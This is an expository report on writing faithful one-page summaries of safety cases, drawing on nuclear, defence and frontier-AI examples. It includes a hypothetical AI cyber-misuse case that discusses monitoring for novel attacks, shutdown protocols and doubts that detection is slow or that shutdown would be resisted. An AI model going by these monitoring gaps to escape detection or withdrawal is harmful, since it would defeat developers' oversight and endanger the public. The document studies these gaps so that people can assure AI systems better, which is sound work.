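# Safety-case summaries: condensing a long safety argument to one page without misleading the reader

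## What a safety case is and why it gets summarised

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, oil platforms, railway signalling and weapons. Since 2024 researchers have also been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The full case for a complicated system is usually far too long for the people who must act on it, so they read a summary instead.

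A safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it makes an argument. A test report records how a system behaved in a test, and a compliance checklist records which rules its builders followed. A safety case has to explain why such results and practices, taken together, justify the belief that the system will not do unacceptable harm. The burden of proof is on the people making the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

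### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that the safety case argues for. The top-level claim, which all the others support, is usually broad, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". Nobody can test such a claim directly, so the writers break it into narrower sub-claims, and break those up in turn, until they reach statements they can check against evidence such as test results, mathematical proofs, incident records or expert opinion. The context specifies the conditions under which the argument holds, including which version of the system the case covers, who may use it and where.

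Breaking up a claim carries a risk of leaving something out. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of arguing that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe on the ground, in the air and in the transition between the two. The argument works only if the part has no other mode of operation. A statement of that kind, explaining why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to support the claim above them, is a side-claim. Each step of the argument then has this form:

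sub-claim 1 AND sub-claim 2 AND … AND side-claim IMPLIES claim

Everything to the left of IMPLIES must be true. Rushby concludes that assumptions differ very little from ordinary sub-claims. A false side-claim does as much damage as a false sub-claim but is easier to overlook.

The steps that rest directly on evidence are looser than this formula suggests. Engineers cannot test every path through even a moderately sized program, so good test results make a claim credible without proving it. According to Rushby, no generally accepted method exists for measuring the strength of such an argument, so someone has to judge it.

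A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or a step in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. Suppose a team claims that a safety valve always closes within a second, and cites a hundred tests. A record of a valve that took three seconds would *rebut* the claim. A faulty timer would *undermine* the evidence. Testing only new valves when the installed ones are ten years old would *undercut* the inference from the tests to the claim.

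Barrett and colleagues work with Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported. Whoever writes the safety case has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

### From reactors to AI models

The UK nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Accidents then led other sectors to take up the idea: an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 people, a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy,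 and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Defence adopted them too, and the European standard for railway signalling, EN 50129, prescribes a safety case in six parts. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the Cullen reforms, but the reforms changed several things at once. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics say that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that many give false assurance.

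Frontier AI adopted safety cases later than other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI safety cases are narrower than those in older industries, where the case begins with the design and continues until the system leaves service. They say AI safety cases concentrate on release and infer safety mainly from the failure of tests to find a problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing was only one part of that process. This seems a fair description of the AI literature so far, though some of it briefly discusses earlier stages.

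### How to read the diagrams

The first safety cases were long prose narratives, and the argument could be hard to find in them. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the argument, though it was often convincing once they had found it. Engineers therefore began to draw the argument as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, still recommends diagrams over pure prose unless the writers can overcome prose's weaknesses, such as cross-references that interrupt the main argument.

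Two notations are in wide use. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London firm Adelard. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York, and the same working group now maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN was partly a response to the problem of length. As REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account of its origins, explains, industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. The two notations show nearly the same things under different names:

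| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The statement to establish | Claim (oval) | Goal (rectangle) |
| How the lower items support it | Argument (rounded box) | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Test results, analyses, records | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) |
| What the step takes for granted | Side-claim, attached to the argument | Assumption or justification (oval marked A or J) |
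| The setting and the meaning of terms | No separate basic symbol | Context (box with rounded ends) |
| Direction of the arrows | From support up to claim | From claim down to support |

A rectangle represents a claim in GSN but a piece of evidence in CAE, so anyone who moves between the two can easily misread a diagram.

In a GSN example that Rushby reproduces, the top rectangle contains the goal that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One of the goals beneath it is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. A parallelogram below that goal gives the strategy of arguing hazard by hazard, and under it are specific goals, such as that a certain hazard will occur with a probability below one in a million per year. Circles at the bottom name the supporting analyses. A small oval to one side, marked A for assumption, states that all hazards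 have been identified. If they have not, the system can be dangerous even if every box in the branch is correct.

GSN allows authors to omit the strategy and the justification where they think these are obvious, and in this example nothing explains how the top goal follows from the goals directly beneath it. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different reasoning. CAE places more emphasis on writing out the justification, which makes the text in each step longer.

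### The case and the report

The UK Ministry of Defence separates the safety case from the document that describes it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's safety management system for the equipment it buys, defines a safety case as a structured argument supported by a body of evidence. The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use and environment. The safety case report "summarises the arguments and evidence of the Safety Case" and records progress on the safety programme.

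The distinction matters most when somebody has to sign. Under the Ministry's procedure, people can approve, accept, endorse or authorise only the report, not the body of evidence. This is sensible because the evidence may sit in several places, some of it with contractors, and it keeps changing for as long as the system is in service. A report is a snapshot from a particular date, so a signature on it has a definite meaning.

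The Ministry distinguishes three kinds of sign-off. A signatory who *agrees* a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. One who *endorses* it asserts that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. One who *authorises* it asserts that it may be issued and accepts responsibility. The authoriser therefore accepts the project's safety risks based on a summary.

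A safety case may have more than one summary. ASEMS distinguishes the executive summary, which briefly shows the approver how strong and complete the arguments are, from the version for a regulator, who needs much more technical detail and references to the underlying documents. Independent auditors and the project's safety committee may also review the report before anyone authorises it. The signatory therefore relies both on the people who wrote the summary and on somebody having compared it with the case.

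Not everyone uses these terms this way. Operators of British gas networks submit a document called a safety case, which the regulator formally accepts. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as an argument in one place and as a report in another. The practical difficulty is the same whatever the terms. ASEMS allows for cases of a few pages where the risk is low, but a nuclear licence requires extensive material. For systems of that sort, the working group says it is common practice to write a concise report that points to the full material.

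### A cyber-misuse case for a frontier model

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed what a safety case might look like for one danger, that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Their template uses an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. They chose this kind of argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. If a model had the dangerous ability, the developer would have to argue instead that safeguards contain it or that the model can be trusted not to use it. Barrett and colleagues later expanded one part of the template with hypothetical details, so the figures below do not describe a real system.

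The top-level claim, C1.1, is that "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. C2.1 is that the model would not increase the capabilities of attackers who use conventional methods. C2.2 is that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike known ones. A side-claim, true by definition, is that every attack is either conventional or novel.

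Developers can test the first sub-claim by picking a threat, such as a person without technical skills looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and giving the model exercises that require the skills needed for that task. They then check that the model scores below the level at which it would raise that person to the standard of a cybersecurity apprentice. Further side-claims are that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's best performance.

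The second sub-claim is harder to support, because nobody can write a test for an attack no one has thought of. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on evidence that, after release, the developer will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument to connect them. CAE permits this, although Rushby notes that its users discourage it. The evidence also doesn't match the claim, because monitoring and shutdown can limit the harm from a novel attack but cannot show that there is *no risk* of one.

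The expanded version supplies some of the missing argument. In place of a bare appeal to monitoring, Barrett and colleagues argue that a novel AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of harm in 7 days, and that 7 days is also the longest it would take to detect such an attack and take the system offline. The second of these claims, C2.2.1, breaks down as follows:

- Incident monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
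- The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.
- Side-claim: these activities follow one another without delay.

The update comes in the middle because it is meant to determine whether the top-level claim still holds. The total is 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days, which leaves no slack. If the update is finished on a Friday and nobody reads it until Monday, the 7-day claim may be false even if every sub-claim is true.

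The fragment has two defeaters. D1 is that novel attacks carried out without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. This challenges the evidence for detection within a day, and Barrett and colleagues think D1 is quite likely to hold up because attackers try to stay hidden. D2 is evidence that decision-makers have failed to follow shutdown protocols because of pressure to keep a system online. The developer's evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. D2 challenges that side-claim, since a real shutdown could cost the company far more than a drill.

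Earlier versions of both doubts appear in the original template, where Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could outpace monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Barrett and colleagues suggest remedies, such as reducing the model's ability to cause novel attacks for the first doubt and giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions for the second. They also attach hypothetical probabilities to the individual steps.

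The fragment also depends on its context. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once it has released the model for anyone to download, it can't stop copies from circulating, so the last of the three steps is no longer possible.

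## One-page summaries and the readers they serve

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, condenses its safety cases into posters and hangs them in the workplaces they cover. Forbes, who worked in AWE's nuclear safety department, described the scheme in *Safety Case on a Page* (2014). AWE already had a shorter document, the Safe Operating Envelope, which sets out the main procedures and equipment that keep a plant safe, but for a large facility even that could be long. The posters are mainly for operators, who run the process from day to day.

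### The AWE poster

All the posters follow one template with four areas: a bow-tie diagram, pictures of the plant, a panel of reference information, and a box recording which version of the safety case the poster matches.

A bow-tie diagram traces an accident from left to right. Lines from the initiating events, the things that can go wrong, start on the far left and converge on a hazardous event in the middle, the point at which operators lose control. The lines then fan out to the possible consequences on the right. The boxes along the lines are safety controls. Those to the left of the hazardous event are meant to prevent it, and those to the right limit the harm once it has happened.

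AWE's template has only blank boxes, so this example is invented. The initiating event is a forklift truck hitting a tank of toxic liquid, and the preventive controls are steel posts around the tank and a ban on driving near it. If both fail, the tank leaks, which is the hazardous event. A low wall then holds the spilled liquid, and an evacuation drill gets people out. The box on the far right might read "several workers seriously poisoned". That is the harm to expect if all the controls fail, so a reader who takes it for a forecast will be needlessly alarmed. A key distinguishes engineered controls, such as the posts, from procedural ones, such as the driving ban.

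AWE chose the bow-tie format partly because research for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had recommended it for explaining major hazards to a workforce. Front-line staff also found it the easiest to understand.

The pictures help operators find the controls. A photograph or plan of the plant goes in the centre, surrounded by close-ups of the controls. Each close-up is numbered to match the bow-tie and has a line about the control's safety function. The information panel lists the facility's name and main hazards, the operating instructions, the tasks that need direct supervision, and a reference to the Safe Operating Envelope. Forbes warns against cutting and pasting from the safety case, because the wording must suit the audience. The operating rules are an exception, because the template requires their exact wording.

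The last area contains the issue box, which records the issue numbers and dates of both the poster and the safety case behind it. The process supervisor signs it as owner. AWE is supposed to review the poster regularly, check it against any change to the plant or the safety case, and reissue it when a new supervisor takes over. Without the box, readers couldn't tell from the poster whether it was out of date.

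By 2014 AWE had produced more than 100 different posters for its nuclear and non-nuclear facilities. According to Forbes, most of the work began with a request from a facility, and many facilities made their own posters with little help from the central safety team. Some operators had known about a piece of equipment but not fully understood its purpose, because it would operate only after a fault. Others had followed a step in a procedure without realising how dangerous it would be to skip it.

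The exercise also exposed faults in the safety cases. In one or two instances, it identified equipment that was known to support safety but was missing from the safety case. Operators also probably would not use some of the measures that the safety case included for limiting the harm from a fault. People began to ask whether the safety case named equipment consistently, and whether a reader could follow it from each hazard to its controls.

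All of this is staff feedback on AWE's own scheme. Forbes reports no comparison with workplaces that had no poster, no test of what operators knew before and after, and no accident figures. AWE hoped for safer behaviour as well as better understanding, but the feedback is almost entirely about understanding and engagement. The facilities that asked for posters may already have been the keenest on safety. The missing equipment is the most persuasive item on the list, because it is a specific error that somebody could check. It seems to have come to light because operators helped to make the poster, so an organisation whose safety office drafts a page alone and emails it round should not expect the same benefit.

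### Why a board needs a different page

Forbes suggests that the poster could also serve a nuclear safety committee that wants an "executive summary" view, or a regulator getting to know the plant. It would be a good introduction for either, but a poor basis for approving anything, because it lists hazards and controls without the argument that those controls are enough. It also has no top-level claim, no side-claim, and no indication of how confident anyone is. Forbes is clear that the poster neither presents the full safety case nor replaces any part of it.

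A bow-tie diagram shows how many controls stand between a fault and an injury, and Forbes counts this as illustrating the depth of the safety argument. But two controls that depend on the same power supply look the same as two independent ones. It also covers only the main faults, so a reader cannot tell which others the writers considered and dropped.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* includes a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which complex coloured diagrams dazzle people and make them overconfident. Kelly had argument diagrams such as GSN in mind, but the warning applies at least as strongly to bow-ties, which, unlike GSN diagrams, don't contain an argument.

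In the cyber-misuse case, an AWE-style poster for the branch about novel attacks would have almost nothing on its preventive side, because this branch relies on catching an attack and stopping it. The other side would have three boxes, for detecting the attack, updating the safety case and taking the model offline. An engineer on call would find this useful. A board director would see three controls in a row and have no way of knowing about D1 and D2, the doubts about slow detection and reluctance to shut down.

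### Five readers and their decisions

According to the Ministry of Defence guidance, writers may have to summarise a safety case "in a number of forms according to the defined readership". In practice, this means identifying the reader and what they have to decide before choosing what goes on the page. The table lists five kinds of reader, what each has to decide, and one item each would need from the cyber-misuse case.

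| Reader | Decision | What the page must hold | From the cyber-misuse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What to do now, and when to stop | Main hazards, controls, limits on use, whom to call | Who may take the model offline, and how quickly |
| Executive or board | Whether to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it | The top-level claim and its conditions, remaining risk, confidence, the most serious open doubts, unfinished actions and their owners | Attacks may go unnoticed for weeks, and managers may resist a shutdown |
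| Regulator | Whether to permit the activity, and what to inspect | Scope, main claims, legal position, known weaknesses, references into the full case | Where to find the evidence for detection within a day |
| Outside reviewer | Whether the argument holds | Main steps, side-claims, assumptions, doubts already considered and the answers to them | The side-claim that the shutdown drill was representative |
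| Public | Whether to tolerate the risk, use the product or object | Who could be harmed and how badly, who benefits, what the developer is withholding and why | What a novel attack could cost people who never use the model |

**Operators.** The AWE poster meets most of an operator's needs, but some operators have to make harder decisions than a process worker does. A worker at AWE who reaches a limit should stop and ask, and every poster has a reminder of this along the bottom. A military commander may have reasons to carry on, and needs to know what that would risk. In the Ministry's template, the safety case report has a section for the operator that covers the limits on use, the main areas of risk, and whatever helps the operator weigh "the operational imperative against safety risk".

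Projects sometimes go ahead with part of the safety case incomplete, using temporary restrictions to compensate. ASEMS lists questions to settle first, such as how the people who need to know will learn of the restrictions, how the restrictions will be enforced, and whether several of them might interact badly. An operator's page is an obvious way to tell people about the restrictions.

With AI, the operator is often a company that has built somebody else's model into its own product. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that people who deploy a system want more than a declaration that it is safe. They want some idea of why it is safe, why they should be confident of that, what environment it suits and how to use it safely. A list of controls is not enough for these readers, because they have a board's questions as well as an operator's.

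**Regulators.** A regulator can demand the full case, so the one-page summary serves mainly as a guide to it. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in 2026, tells them to judge a case on the available information, wherever the operating company has put it. The quality of the summary should therefore not change their judgement of the case. ONR also expects a safety case to state the limits of its validity, including time periods and assumptions. A summary for regulators should include these limits because they determine what the permission covers. ONR expects companies to disclose where they have used AI to draft or analyse the case, and it would make sense to apply this to the summary too.

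**Outside reviewers** look for where the argument fails, so they need its structure more than its conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the case, normally hidden but available on request, so that evaluators can see whether someone has already considered their doubts. A one-page summary has room for only the few most important refuted defeaters.

A small diagram may help this reader if it comes with text. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine developers, analysts, assessors and researchers. An assessor at a US certifying agency said that the diagrams give a quick overview. Five of the nine discussed adding text and tables to the diagrams, and one safety analyst reported using GSN only in small amounts, among text and tables. Nine people are too few to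 settle the matter, but two of them were assessors, whose job is close to this reader's.

**The public.** Bloomfield and Rushby list failure to communicate claims to the public and other stakeholders as one of three main ways AI assurance might go wrong. They also say that deciding how much risk is tolerable is a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. A page that gives only a probability of failure leaves out what people need to answer that question. The Ministry of Defence says that unclassified safety documents should generally be open to inspection by "authorised public representatives", so ordinary readers have to rely on someone else's reading. Its report template has no section written for the public. AI developers may also be legally required to publish a summary, but one that satisfies the law may still be of little use to the public.

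### Does the Ministry's template invite reassurance?

For the executive or board, the Ministry supplies a template. The executive summary comes first in the safety case report, and it should enable the duty holder, who is answerable for the system's risks in use, to assure others that safety requirements have been or will be met. It should do this by:

- confirming that work on the safety case has progressed, or is progressing, satisfactorily
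- confirming that all other stakeholders have acknowledged their safety responsibilities
- recommending "or otherwise" that the project move to its next stage, and confirming that the safety risks of that stage can be satisfactorily managed.

The word "confirming" appears three times, and only "or otherwise" allows for bad news. The first two items cover how the project is run and contain no information about the hazard. Somebody could follow the template exactly and still leave out the remaining risk and every open doubt. For the cyber-misuse case, the summary might report that work was on schedule, that the monitoring and operations teams had accepted their responsibilities, and that the risks of release were manageable. The first two statements could be true, but D1 and D2 call the third into question, and the board would not know that from the summary.

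This is hard to reconcile with the same guidance's statement elsewhere that the approver needs to see how strong and complete the arguments are. Progress on the work doesn't show that, since a team can finish every task on time and still have a weak argument.

The Ministry has a reasonable defence. ASEMS defines assurance as adequate confidence and evidence that safety requirements have been met, so "provide assurance" is supposed to mean more than offering comfort. Projects are meant to adapt the template. The body of the report must also cover any requirement that the system is unlikely to meet, the remaining risk, unfinished actions with the organisation responsible for each, and any counter-evidence that might invalidate the safety case. ASEMS treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, which the report must state clearly if it applies. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable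 measure, the project must take it to a senior officer or official. The report must include any written agreement to run the risk, with the reasons for it and the circumstances in which it applies.

The guidance therefore forbids writers to hide bad news but lets them put it where a busy reader will not get to it. The template invites reassurance, at least for a reader who stops after the first page. The nuclear regulator, ONR, was more careful in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide it has since replaced. That guide quoted a principle that writers should clearly identify potential weaknesses, for example in the summary or main conclusions. The corresponding list in the 2026 guide keeps the duty to identify weaknesses but does not suggest where to put them.

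The Ministry's template would be easy to repair. Writers could replace "confirming that" with "stating whether" and bring the remaining risk and the counter-evidence forward from the body of the report. They could also state separately how safe the system is and how confident they are in that assessment, two judgements that Bloomfield and Rushby expect from any assurance case. A board needs the second judgement to know how much to rely on the first. For example, writers might judge that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour and be 95% confident in that figure, which means they expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

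### Should the case itself be shorter?

Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft whose safety case had missed the fatal danger, thought safety cases themselves had grown too long. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeated to a nuclear industry audience his 2009 advice that a safety case should be Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite (SHAPED). Home-grown means that the organisation writes it in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

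Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were repetitive and impenetrable, and that consultants often made them long to justify their invoices. Worse, in his view, the safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He wanted one concise document for each type of aircraft or other equipment, backed by a single register of risks. He wanted to call it a "Risk Case", because people writing a "safety case" are tempted to assume from the start that the equipment is safe. Lord Cullen had expressed a similar view in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where he thought a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where the details could be found.

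The nuclear regulator, ONR, is now moving in this direction. According to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a new guide for inspectors replaces two earlier ones and is meant to return safety cases to being "practical, operational documents". The change followed a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister, and part of the motive is to build nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. ONR says this will not compromise safety standards. It is too early to know, because the regulator has so far simplified only its own guidance and operators have not yet simplified their safety cases.

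AWE designed its poster to meet the six SHAPED criteria. That is a sensible use of them, but Haddon-Cave meant them for the safety case itself, which can remain as long and obscure as before. The most valuable criterion may be "home-grown", which is unrelated to length. AWE's staff found the missing equipment after operators joined in, and they might have found it just as well while working on a long document.

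On the second view, the full case will be long, so the effort should go into organising it in layers. Under ONR's guide, the top layer is typically an overall safety report, which sets out the claims and main arguments and summarises the hazards, safety measures, remaining risk and legal position. This report should be "meaningful if read in isolation" and direct readers to the rest of the case. The next layer contains reports on individual facilities or activities, and the layer below that contains the analyses, test data and training records. The language at each level should suit its readers.

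Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect evaluators, rather than developers, to write a short "sentencing statement" that gives the people deploying a system the reasons for trusting it and the conditions on its use. Evaluators have less reason than developers to make the system look good. Bloomfield and Rushby think many safety cases can be summarised by listing their "theories" (standard pieces of argument, ideally approved by experts in advance) and showing how these fit together. This is difficult for AI because few such theories exist, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves complain of the lack.

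A layered safety case works only if readers turn to the lower layers when they need to. If the top report makes sense in isolation, readers can easily stop there. One of Kelly's traps in the Military Aviation Authority's manual is a diagram that claims "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. Readers who follow the reference may struggle. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, practitioners rated the difficulty of navigating and understanding large cases as the most important of seven challenges.

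In both views, somebody reads a short document that rests on much more material. Haddon-Cave's concise case had a risk register behind it, and Lord Cullen's pointed to details held elsewhere. The views differ mainly over whether the short document is the safety case or only a summary of one, and so over how much care its owners will take with it.

A third view is that no major decision should rest on a summary alone. Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod strongly supports this view, though he does not state it as a rule. The supposedly complete safety case was "signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", although 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. His review recommended discouraging PowerPoint because it leads audiences to watch when they should be thinking. He also quotes a former railway inspector's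 evidence that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

The rule is unworkable if taken literally, because no director will read an entire nuclear safety case, and under the Ministry's procedure the report is the only thing anyone can sign. A more practical rule would require someone independent of the writers to read the full case, and their findings to go directly to the decision-maker. The Ministry partly does this by including the independent safety auditor's own report in the safety case report when a project has engaged one. ASEMS also warns that problems may go undetected if reviewers have too little time.

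The rule should apply more strictly to decisions that cannot be undone. A board that lets anyone download a model cannot recall it if the approval was a mistake, so it has more reason than most to hear first from someone who has read the whole case.

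## What makes a summary faithful

Anyone comparing a summary with the full safety case needs to know what counts as a mismatch. Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, a signatory confirms that the safety case report "fairly represents" the current situation, but ASEMS does not spell out what would make the report unfair, and a report can be unfair without containing a false sentence.

In this report, a summary is faithful if the full case supports every statement in it, and if it omits nothing material, keeps the case's conditions and limits of use, and expresses no more confidence than the case does. The examples below come from the hypothetical cyber-misuse case.

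| Condition | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Support:** the full case supports every statement | "A test of the emergency shutdown succeeded." | "Independent experts watched a successful test of the emergency shutdown." |
| **Completeness:** nothing material is missing | "The developer expects to detect novel attacks within a day, but novel attacks without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks." | "The developer expects to detect novel attacks within a day." |
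| **Limits:** the conditions and limits of use survive | "The developer can withdraw the model only while it runs on the developer's own servers." | "The developer can withdraw the model." |
| **Confidence:** the summary does not raise it | "Test results make it credible that the model would not help conventional attackers." | "Tests prove that the model would not help conventional attackers." |

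The limits condition could count as part of completeness, since leaving out a limit is an omission. It is worth listing separately because limits often sit outside the main argument (in GSN they go in context boxes at the side), so someone who condenses only the argument can easily omit them.

Confidence is easy to misstate because a safety claim may itself contain a probability, which readers can mistake for confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer could claim that a model poses no cyber risk and have only modest confidence in the argument, or make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that harm above a certain amount is improbable. A summary that pairs the strong claim with the higher confidence overstates the developer's case.

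A summary can also understate confidence, and a board might then reject a system that is safe enough. The support condition should catch most of these errors, because it requires the full case to support statements of doubt as well as reassurance.

### Faithfulness in research on automatic summaries

Computer scientists who study automatic summarisation use "faithful" in a narrower sense, roughly that of the support condition. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez and colleagues (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of news articles and sorted the errors into intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Language models have since improved so much that this figure is no guide to current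 ones, but the distinction is still useful.

The mention of independent experts in the table is an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic one would be "the developer detects attacks within 5 days and updates the safety case within 1". Both numbers come from the case, but the writer has attached them to the wrong steps. A check of the numbers alone would miss this error.

A summary can be faithful without using the source's own words. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a model that correctly reported three fugitives, although the number "three" appeared nowhere in the article. Likewise, a safety-case summary can give a figure of 7 days for detection and shutdown even if the full case lists only steps of 1, 5 and 1 days.

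A writer who knows something important that the safety case lacks should get it into the case first, or label it clearly in the summary as coming from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests that adding true facts from outside the source could sometimes improve a summary. That may be right for news, but the signatory of a safety summary assumes that somebody has reviewed the evidence behind each statement. Nobody has reviewed a fact that the writer added from memory, so adding one defeats the purpose of the signature. The addition may also be false. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (content not found in the source) that Maynez and colleagues found were wrong.

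*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes FactCC, an automatic tool that labels each sentence of a summary according to whether it follows from the source. The paper criticizes the label for being all-or-nothing, since a mild paraphrase and a complete fabrication can get the same one. A bigger problem for safety summaries is that tools like this check only the sentences on the page, so they can't detect omissions and would pass even a blank page. To judge completeness, the checker has to know what is in the full case and what decision the reader will use the summary to make.

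### True sentences that mislead

Suppose the board receives a page that says: "The developer monitors for novel attacks. It has a plan to take the model offline within a day. A test of the plan succeeded." The full case supports each sentence, but a director would reasonably conclude from them that the company could stop a novel attack quickly. The doubts about slow detection (D1) and reluctance to shut down (D2) call that conclusion into question.

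The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes giving as much relevant information as the purpose requires. They can therefore infer things the speaker never stated, which Grice called implicatures. In the best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy job and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher would otherwise have praised the student's philosophy.

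Directors expect a one-page safety summary written for their decision to mention any serious doubt, so when it mentions none, they take that as good news. They know that a single page leaves out most of the detail, but they expect the writer to have kept what matters most.

Research papers contain the same kind of error. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* reports that Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in "over 30%" of summaries, but the original figure is "more than 70%". The restatement is literally true, since anything above 70% is also above 30%. But readers assume that a writer has given the most informative figure available, so they will conclude that most of the summaries were fine. The error is probably a slip, but a similar one in a safety summary could lead someone to approve the wrong system.

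Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. On the board's page, the sentence "the test did not show whether managers would agree to a real shutdown" would cancel it. A one-page summary usually has room for a sentence of that length.

When a writer misleads in this way on purpose, psychologists call it paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. A lie of commission uses a false statement, while a lie of omission is a passive failure to disclose a relevant fact. In one of the paper's experiments, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could either tell the truth or lie by saying the car had never had problems. The other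 could either tell the truth or palter by saying it drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before.

In the second group 71% chose to mislead, against 55% in the first, even though the palter was less profitable than the lie. Participants earned a dollar if the car sold, and the chance of a sale was 80% with the lie, 60% with the palter and 30% with the truth. They also rated the palter much more ethical than the lie, with average scores of 4.05 and 2.12 on a seven-point scale. In other experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that people who paltered judged their own conduct more kindly than the people they had misled did, and that a palter seemed worse when it answered a direct question.

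An imaginary car sale for a dollar is very different from writing a safety summary, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on engineers. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a rule against false statements is enough. Writers who would never give a board a false statement may be comfortable giving it a true but misleading one. The finding on direct questions also suggests that a board should ask specific questions, such as whether anyone has reason to think a shutdown would be delayed, because an evasive answer would then be harder to excuse.

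One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the data for each study in the paper. Three of the other four authors say that Gino did not collect the data for the car experiment, and the fourth does not know. The same three say that Gino was involved in a survey in which 52% of 184 executives admitted to paltering in at least some negotiations, so it is safer not to rely on that figure.

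### Which omissions are material

Securities law deals with the same problem, because companies that sell shares have an obvious motive to mislead investors with true statements. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule does not cover pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by saying "I had dessert" to the parents, and makes a pure omission by saying nothing.

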